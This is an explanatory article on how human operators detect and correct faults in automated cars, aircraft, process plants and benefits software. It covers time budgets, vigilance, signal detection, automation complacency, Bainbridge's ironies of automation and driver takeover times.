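# Human intervention in automated systems: detecting and correcting faults in vehicles, aircraft and automated processes

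## What an operator needs in order to correct a fault

Human intervention in an automated system means that a person notices the system doing the wrong thing and corrects it. Drivers do this in cars that steer themselves, pilots with autopilots, control-room staff in power plants, and officials with software that calculates benefits. Engineers and legislators rely on these people as a safeguard. Here, an *operator* is the person whose job is to notice and correct a fault. A *fault* is any case in which the automation does the wrong thing, whether because a part broke, an input was bad, the design contained an error or the situation was beyond the system's limits.

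For example, a car on a motorway may keep its lane by following the painted lines. At some roadworks, the contractor has painted new lines that shift the traffic to the left, but the old ones still show, and the car follows them towards a row of barriers. It does not sound a warning. The driver has to see that the car is going the wrong way, work out that it is tracking the wrong lines, decide to steer rather than brake because a lorry is close behind, and turn the wheel. The car still has to move back across before it reaches the first barrier.

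### Five steps and a time limit

Every intervention follows the same order. The operator notices the fault, diagnoses it, chooses a response and acts, and then the action takes effect. The last step depends on the machine, which may respond slowly or not at all. In a reflex, diagnosing and choosing still happen but take almost no time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses nearly the same division in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating how often people fail at safety tasks. The method distinguishes detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams for tasks that need more than one team. A task fails if any of these functions that it requires fails.

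All five steps have to fit into the *time budget*: the time between a warning, or the first visible sign of a fault, and the point after which harm can no longer be avoided. As a formula:

*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to choose + time to act + time to take effect < time budget*

The last item on the left, the time the vehicle takes to respond, is easy to forget. A driver who turns the wheel only a moment before the barrier will still crash. In an invented but plausible example, a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and its drift becomes visible 150 metres before the barrier, so there are 5 seconds in which to correct it. The driver takes 1 second to notice the drift, 0.8 to diagnose it, 0.4 to choose a response and 0.3 to turn the wheel, and the car takes 2 to move back across. The total is 4.5 seconds, which leaves a margin of half a second. A one-second look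 at a phone at the wrong moment would last longer than that margin, and the car would hit the barrier.

The time an operator requires and the time available both vary, because people differ in speed and the same fault can develop quickly or slowly. The NRC therefore treats both times as probability distributions and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available.

Having enough time is only part of it, because the operator must also get each step right. The steps build on one another (nobody diagnoses a fault they have not noticed), so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

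*P(success) = P(notice) × P(diagnose | notice) × P(choose | diagnose) × P(act | choose) × P(effect | act)*

The upright bar means "given that the steps so far have succeeded". If each of the four human steps succeeds 90% of the time and the machine always responds, the overall chance of correcting a fault is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%. An operator who looks dependable at each step therefore fails to correct about one fault in three. If the machine also responds only 90% of the time, the share of faults corrected drops to 59%.

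By the same arithmetic, raising one of the four steps from 90% to 99% lifts the total to 72%. But if operators notice only one fault in ten, the total is only 10% even if they carry out every later step perfectly. This calculation leaves out second chances. Someone who picks the wrong remedy may see that nothing has improved and try another, if there is time, and the NRC lets its analysts add a recovery factor for this.

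### Faults with a warning and faults without

A fault is much easier to notice when the system gives a warning. In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International, the engineering body that sets the usual vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a steering feature that loses one of its cameras. The car displays a malfunction message and switches the feature off, and the driver must steer at once. Because of the message, the driver does not have to discover the problem, but may have very little time to respond.

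The roadworks case is an *unannounced fault*, meaning that the system gives no warning and the operator must notice the fault unaided. The car is following lines it has found, and its software registers no error that could trigger an alarm. Better alarms do not easily fix this, because a system able to recognise that it had picked the wrong lines could usually have picked the right ones. SAE International does not count a passing lapse of this sort as a system failure when it stems from the design limits of a driver-support feature. That is a reasonable engineering definition, but a driver heading for a barrier is in the same danger either way.

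Faults also differ in how many decisions they affect. Benefits software may get a single case wrong, say by misreading one payslip. An official who spots the mistake can correct it by *overriding* the decision, meaning stopping or replacing it. But if a rule in the software is wrong, every decision that depends on it is wrong too, and overriding one does not correct the others. An official who sees files one at a time may never notice the pattern, and someone else usually has the authority to switch the system off. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of the exams regulator Ofqual. In 2020 Ofqual's grading algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisers had no power to alter the algorithm.

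Cars also have faults of this wider kind. Each driver at the roadworks can steer one car away from the barrier, but only the manufacturer can change the software that will send the next car towards it.

### Driving levels and autopilots

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to which tasks the person does and which the system does. Most arguments about intervention concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

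| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | When the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver, all the time | Driver takes over immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | Car, within set limits | Car; the driver may look away | Car asks, and the driver takes over |
| 4, high automation | Car, within set limits | Car | Car brings itself to a safe stop |

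A Level 2 car cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise it, and dealing with unannounced faults is a normal part of the driver's job. The level does not measure how much the car can do. In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, DeMattia describes Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro as a true point-to-point system. It can drive through a city from start to destination, but it is still Level 2, and the driver must watch the road and keep hands on the wheel. The level also does not describe what drivers actually do, so a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver in SAE International's scheme.

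At Level 3 the car issues a *takeover request* to signal that the driver should resume control, and it can keep driving for "at least several seconds" afterwards. Researchers measure *takeover time* from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, which excludes the time the car then takes to respond. The driver must also react to evident failures, such as a broken suspension part, that may not trigger a request. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, some cars use an *automatic fallback*, a safe action such as slowing to a stop in the lane, but Level 3 doesn't require a car to be able to reach a safe stop by itself in every case.

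Level 4 automation closes the second gap because the car must always be able to reach a safe stop on its own. Its occupants are passengers, and designers may even prevent them from taking over if, as SAE International reasons, preventing it can reduce the risk of a crash.

Carmakers have recently been moving away from Level 3, the middle of this scale. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is not offering its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing it. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, reports that Mercedes is also leaving Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis advance. Private drivers will therefore mostly face the Level 2 task of catching faults unaided for the time being.

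An aircraft's autopilot is closer to Level 2 than its name suggests. It holds the altitude or heading that the pilots select, or follows a route they enter, and it can land if the aircraft and runway are suitably equipped. It does not check whether the selected values make sense, so if a pilot enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot flies to it. It does not divert around storms on its own, and it generally does not handle emergencies. When it loses the sensor data it needs, or the aircraft leaves the range of conditions it can handle, it typically disconnects with an alarm. The crew then has to fly the aircraft by hand from whatever state it is in.

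### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examine what must be true of the person overseeing a system before a fault occurs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. The operator has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or if the workplace ignores the operator's interventions by default.

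*Epistemic access* means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding the system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, and they criticise the list of oversight measures in Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act for leaving inputs out. In the roadworks case, for example, a driver who could see on a display which lines the car was tracking would diagnose the fault sooner.

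A person has *self-control* if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep takes this ability away. The job can too, because watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. A person has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk. Someone can lack such intentions without malice. For example, a recruiter whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates has a motive to leave an unfair ranking alone, and an official who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

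These conditions correspond to time, information and the practical ability to act, though not one to one. Causal power is the ability to act, and epistemic access is information. Self-control belongs partly to both, since an inattentive operator neither takes in what the display shows nor responds to it. Intentions determine whether an operator uses a power they formally have. Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a condition, but treat time pressure as something that weakens the others. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, for example, and an operator may be physically unable to press an override button that works only for a split second. This is accurate, but it is clearer to treat time as a separate condition for cars and aircraft, where the available time alone often determines the outcome.

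The account is conceptual, and the paper says that finding out which practical factors support which condition will take considerable empirical research. It also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and leaves open how much is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, accepts the four conditions and adds advice from research on work design, arguing that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely.

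Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an operator with no working means of intervention is not responsible for the harm, even if the job title suggests otherwise. People seem to sense this. In the drone-oversight experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings concern how operators feel and don't establish how well they correct faults.

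### Why more time does not make correction likely by itself

The time an operator has to correct a fault varies between systems by a factor of about a million. A driver has seconds, while a pilot has seconds near the ground and often minutes in cruise. NUREG-1852 (2007), the NRC's report on what nuclear plant staff must do by hand after a fire, covers time budgets from tens of minutes or less up to several hours. A benefits office can have months to correct a wrong decision before the damage to the claimant becomes irreversible.

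The NRC does not assume that success rises in step with the time available, even for well-trained crews. The criteria in NUREG-1852 include time to diagnose the problem and carry out the action, plus extra time for obstacles such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke. However much time a crew has, it must also have instruments that show the need for the action, guide the people performing it and confirm that it worked.

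The error formula in IDHEAS-ECA gives the reason in mathematical form:

*P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)*

Here Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, and Pc is the probability that the operator fails at one of the mental or physical steps despite having enough time. The operator in the earlier example has four steps, each with a 90% chance of success, so Pc is about 34%. If Pt is 20%, the overall chance of failure is about 48%. With unlimited time, Pt is zero, but the operator still fails 34% of the time. In practice Pc would also fall a little, because the NRC counts time pressure among the twenty factors that can make errors more likely. But the same list includes missing information, poor displays, unfamiliar situations and inadequate training, which a longer deadline would not fix.

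In a benefits office, the time available to correct a fault can be much longer than the time spent looking for one. An official may close a file after ten minutes, and nobody looks at it again during the months when the harm could still be avoided. If the file appeared to be in order the first time, rereading the same screen will probably not change the verdict. Extra time helps when it brings new information, such as a complaint from the claimant or a colleague's check of the original documents, to someone with the authority to change the decision.

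## Why people miss faults in automation that usually works

When an automated system gives no warning of a fault, detecting it depends entirely on the operator, and people are poor at noticing rare events. This problem became apparent during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. The observers had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on.

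### Detection over a long watch

At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran a clock test in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Many later experiments confirmed it, with at least half of the loss usually occurring within the first 15 minutes.

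A 10% drop is modest, and people's initial detection rate matters at least as much. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. Participants detected roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at the start and about 50% to 75% at the end. Even at the start, they missed roughly 15% to 33% of the signals, which were far more frequent than faults in any automation that people would agree to use.

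Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an instruction to "stay alert at all times" is a weak safeguard. Noyes, in a short history of the field, adds that shorter working periods helped and that amphetamines helped for a while.

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Even if that is true, the size of the decline in attention varies greatly with the task. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, performed steadily throughout the session. An operator whose system fails once a year does not get that much practice at detecting real faults.

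### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Signal detection theory* separates two possible causes of missed signals that a count of the misses can't distinguish. An observer always has some evidence that might indicate a fault, and has to decide how much is enough to report one. For example, a car on lane-keeping wobbles slightly all day, and the driver must judge whether the latest wobble means the car is starting to drift out of the lane. Reporting a real fault is a *hit*, failing to report it is a *miss*, and reporting a fault that isn't there is a *false alarm*.

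*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the observer can tell a fault from normal operation. It is the difference between the average evidence with a fault and without one, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a fault. An observer with high sensitivity can still miss most faults if their criterion is strict.

The theory also gives the best criterion for a given situation. The observer should report a fault when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise with a fault as without one, where

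*β = [P(no fault) ÷ P(fault)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]*

As faults become rarer, β rises, so the best observer demands stronger evidence. The table shows this for an observer with a sensitivity of 2, assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad and that the evidence follows a bell curve of equal width in both situations.

| Share of checks with a fault | Faults detected | False alarms, as a share of fault-free checks |
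|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer sees equally well in all three rows. The share of faults detected falls from 84% to 10% only because faults are rarer, and an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should accept that drop.

In safety work, a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as harmful, β in the bottom row returns to 1 and the observer should again detect 84% of faults. But in 10,000 checks, that observer would catch 84 faults and raise about 1,570 false alarms, so around 95% of the interventions would be unnecessary. It takes unusual persistence to keep interrupting a system when the interruptions are so rarely needed, particularly if colleagues or passengers are watching. Officials who review automated decisions face the same problem when nearly all of their files are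 correct.

People lower their criterion for reporting a target when they expect targets to be more common. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Both hits and false alarms rose as these rows became more common, as a lower criterion would predict.

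It is less clear whether the criterion also explains the decline *during* a watch. Broadbent and Gregory found in the 1960s that observers' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity held steady, but Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that briefly paused, found a loss of sensitivity. To reconcile these results, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in most of 138 experimental conditions, far more than that rule predicts.

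*The vigilance decrement* raises two doubts about those losses of sensitivity. Observers in many of the experiments made very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. They may also have stopped attending for parts of the watch, by looking away or daydreaming. A person who is not attending produces neither hits nor false alarms, so in the statistics these lapses look much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. For operators of real systems, lapses of attention seem at least as important as either of those changes. A driver who is reading a message isn't looking at the lane, so even a low criterion would not help them notice that the car is drifting.

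### Reliable automation and competing tasks

Most operators have other tasks besides watching for faults. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested what happens when those tasks compete with monitoring. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in its systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

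The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those in the alternating group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

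The constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor, so high reliability alone does not explain the result. People seem to pay less attention to automation that behaves consistently when they have other work to do. They performed well when monitoring was their only task, whereas people in the clock test missed many signals even though they also had a single task. One possible reason for the difference is that the clock's double step lasts only a moment. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that signals become easier to detect the longer they last, up to about four seconds.

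Parasuraman and colleagues called their finding *automation complacency*, meaning that people watch an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. A related term, *automation bias*, covers errors in acting on a system's output. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the two together and concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

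Research on driving has produced similar findings. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on cars that only control their speed and cars that also steer. In both, drivers who took up other tasks knew less about the traffic around them than drivers in full manual control. For partial automation, however, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, with only some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road.

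*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a simulator experiment that tracked drivers' attention through a fault. Forty people drove a car with conditional automation along 33 kilometres of motorway, with YouTube videos available on a tablet. In one drive, the experimenters added heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and the threat of losing half the payment. Drivers watched the road more under these conditions and took manual control more often. In another drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Monitoring rose as soon as the swerving began and fell as soon as it stopped.

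Ebinger and colleagues had expected the extra watchfulness to fade slowly. It disappeared quickly, so one visible fault did very little to protect drivers against the next, and their stated trust in the car recovered fully. The drivers did respond sensibly to signs of danger, but no such signs precede a first unannounced fault on a clear day.

### The dispute over complacency

Critics of the term "complacency" point out that an operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once. The operator has to *sample* them, and it makes sense to look less often at one that rarely shows anything new. Even someone who samples perfectly will miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked.

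*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model that scores each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and identifies the most efficient. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. If complacency had caused the inefficiency, one would expect their monitoring to get worse as they grew used to the system.

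This is a good argument against inferring an attitude from a score, but it does not show that the monitoring was adequate, since the same participants were still further from the best strategy than others. Checks that suit an operator's workload can also be far too infrequent to catch a fault in the time available. In the earlier roadworks example, the later steps took 3.5 of the 5 seconds available, leaving 1.5 seconds to notice the drift. Suppose the driver glances at the road once every 10 seconds and recognises the problem instantly. If the drift begins at a random moment, the chance that a glance falls within those 1.5 seconds is 1.5 ÷ 10, or 15%. The driver would notice the other 85% of such faults too late, even though glancing every 10 seconds might be a perfectly reasonable response to a system that fails once a year.

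Critics also object to how investigators use the word "complacency" after accidents. An investigator learns that a pilot missed a warning sign, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for the miss, with no other evidence for it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, makes the broader complaint that human factors engineering, the field that fits work and machines to people, tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability. The paper argues that this variation is indispensable, and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it.

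The charge of circularity is fair against many accident narratives, but it does not apply to the 1993 experiment. The experimenters set the automation's reliability in advance and compared groups, so the difference in detection did not depend on hindsight. The experiment cannot establish that the participants were lazy or overconfident. There is also evidence against a general tendency to overtrust machines. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people often underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expected perfection and reacted strongly to errors. We can defensibly claim only that people with competing tasks detect fewer failures in automation that behaves consistently, which need not be due to their character.

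### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Missed faults may come more from the design of the job than from the person doing it. Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation* is the best-known analysis of this problem, and focuses mainly on chemical and other process plants. It describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and the operator has to deal with the results. The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks were too hard to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them.

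Operators of automated systems still have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. The operator then also has to work out whether an odd response from the plant comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. A takeover usually means that something unusual is wrong, so Bainbridge argues that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment.

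Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment, and this knowledge is short-lived. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has not had that time, so any quick decision has to be based on minimal information.

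Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. This overstates the laboratory results, which show only a partial decline. Alarms should still be used to detect rare events, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

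Bainbridge considered a different irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot repeat the calculation in real time, so can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is also a poor way to check the computer.

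Good automatic control can hide a fault. Suppose a pipe develops a slow leak and the controller opens a valve a little further each minute to keep the pressure constant. The pressure gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the operator has little time to respond. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor what they control for unusual changes.

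Bainbridge ends by observing that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Much of the argument rests on examples rather than measurement. In one example, managers had to be present at a plant at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Switching to manual may also have been a sensible way for the operators to keep in practice.

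### Losing track of the situation

Bainbridge's operators came in early to build what psychologists later called *situation awareness*, which includes perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People who move from controlling a system to supervising it can lose some of this awareness. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervision, calls the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which operators may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response when the automation fails.

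In a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, participants did a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. As the program took over more of the work, participants' situation awareness fell, and so did their performance after it broke down. Intermediate levels of automation preserved both better than full automation. Participants had no other task, so competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation. People seem to learn less about a situation when they only watch decisions being made.

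Later experiments gave mixed results, and a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise and defend that meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Its main finding was that with more automation, people perform worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation here means that a system does a larger share of a task or takes on later stages of it. The stages, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

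Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (+0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared systems that interpret information with systems that also choose an action, the correlations were +0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that operators should keep some part in decisions if their ability to take over matters. However, the −0.90 is less reliable than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments in the analysis also used students performing simplified tasks.

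In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews performed no worse when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, which would make it risky to apply findings from student experiments to a control room.

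Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The automation was a computerised procedure system that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief equipment. In the failure scenario, a plant valve did not close, but the procedure system kept working. Better software could well help a crew find a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself fails or gives wrong guidance. They also object that the situation awareness questions covered which plant parameters were important, not their current values, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that out-of-the-loop problems increased with automation.

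The objection about the valve seems decisive for unannounced faults in automation, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. The simulator study gives some reassurance that extra software support does not make professional crews worse at handling a fault in the plant itself. Neither side has measured how the same crews would perform if the software showed an open valve as closed.

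## How long drivers take to resume control

When a Level 3 car reaches a limit, such as missing lane markings or the end of the stretch of motorway it can handle, it signals the driver to take over through a sound, a light or a vibration in the seat. The driver therefore doesn't have to notice the problem, which is the step people do worst. The other steps still take time, and the driver may begin them with a film playing and both hands on a tablet.

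### From the request to stable control

A driver watching a film who hears a request to take over must look up, work out what is happening on the road and decide whether to steer or brake. They must also put down the tablet and move their hands and feet to the controls before making a first input. The car may then need several more seconds to settle in its lane at a sensible speed. The stages overlap, so a driver may grab the wheel while still working out why the request came.

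Researchers have timed almost every point in this sequence. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the first eye movement, the moment the eyes reach the road, the moment the hands reach the wheel, and the first intervention. The choice of endpoint matters because drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites findings that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. If drivers reach for the wheel equally fast whether the road ahead is clear or blocked, that time is a poor measure of what they have understood.

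Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which experimenters usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel.

Even a deliberate input does not mean that the driver has the car under control. A startled driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of an unsafe response.

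Researchers have not agreed on how to score a takeover after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, some of which conflict. One team treated a long remaining time to collision with the obstacle as a sign of a good takeover. Another objected that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for the people in the car and does not help the driver behind.

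### The 2.7-second average

The standard benchmark comes from Zhang and colleagues, who combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how much time they had.

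Drivers consistently took longer to resume control when the situation was less urgent. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, they took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. With time to spare, people sensibly check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

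They also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. In its baseline case, the situation is urgent, there are no other road users to consider, and the car has at least Level 3 automation. The request to take over includes a sound, and the driver is looking at something other than the road but not holding a device.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
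|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Request also includes vibration | 1.80 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The model estimates the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding a device raises the estimated time by 26%, and the presence of other road users raises it by 20%. Without either effect, the estimate is 2.15 seconds, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

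Direct comparisons within experiments found effects in the same direction. Compared with having no other task, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, while looking at a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although only a handful of studies made that comparison. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious, and they recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

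Practice also shortens takeover times. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, so the benchmark describes people who had some practice. A driver whose car hands over control once a month, without notice, is more like a first-time participant.

The average also leaves out drivers who never took over, because they have no takeover time. These cases matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show what time budget would be safe.

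Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the benchmark with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real vehicles, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, about half the benchmark. They take this as a sign that simulator results can differ substantially from results on the road. But those records came from test drives with trained drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so ordinary drivers may not be that fast. People may also respond less urgently in a simulator because nothing can hurt them. The direction of the effects, such as the delay from holding a phone, probably carries over to real roads better than the exact number of seconds.

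### The slow end of the distribution

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no upper limit on how long a person can take, so takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

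As an illustration, suppose that takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4. These are round numbers, but they are close to the 3.41 and 1.39 seconds that one experiment recorded for older drivers in dense traffic. The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is then

*P(time > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)*

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The spread σ is the square root of ln(1 + (1.4 ÷ 3.5)²), or 0.385, and the centre μ is ln 3.5 − σ² ÷ 2, or 1.179. For 7 seconds, the value in the brackets is 1.99, and about 2.3% of the curve lies above it. The last column of the table shows the result for an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

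| Takeover time | Share of drivers who are slower, lognormal | Same share, ordinary bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 13% | 14% |
| 7 seconds | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 0.0002% |

The bell curve and the lognormal curve agree at 5 seconds but differ greatly at 10. An engineer who assumed a bell curve would expect two drivers in a million to need more than 10 seconds to resume control, while the lognormal curve gives nearly 1,800 in a million.

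Small experiments are unlikely to reveal this tail. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected had about 20 participants. With the distribution above, a group of 20 has a 3.5% chance of including anyone who needs more than 10 seconds. An experiment would need about 1,700 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

### Time budgets that are too short or too long

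When an automated car can predict that it will reach its limits, its designers must choose how early it should alert the driver to take over. Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds, but the researchers who tested this interval often found it too short. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the experiments differed and partly because the researchers had different goals. Some were trying to prevent collisions, while others also cared about comfort or not holding up traffic.

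The time budget has to cover the takeover time and whatever the driver must do afterwards. Liang and colleagues write it as a sum:

*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

In the experiments compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first input, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after that. One team that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the rate the team had set as acceptable.

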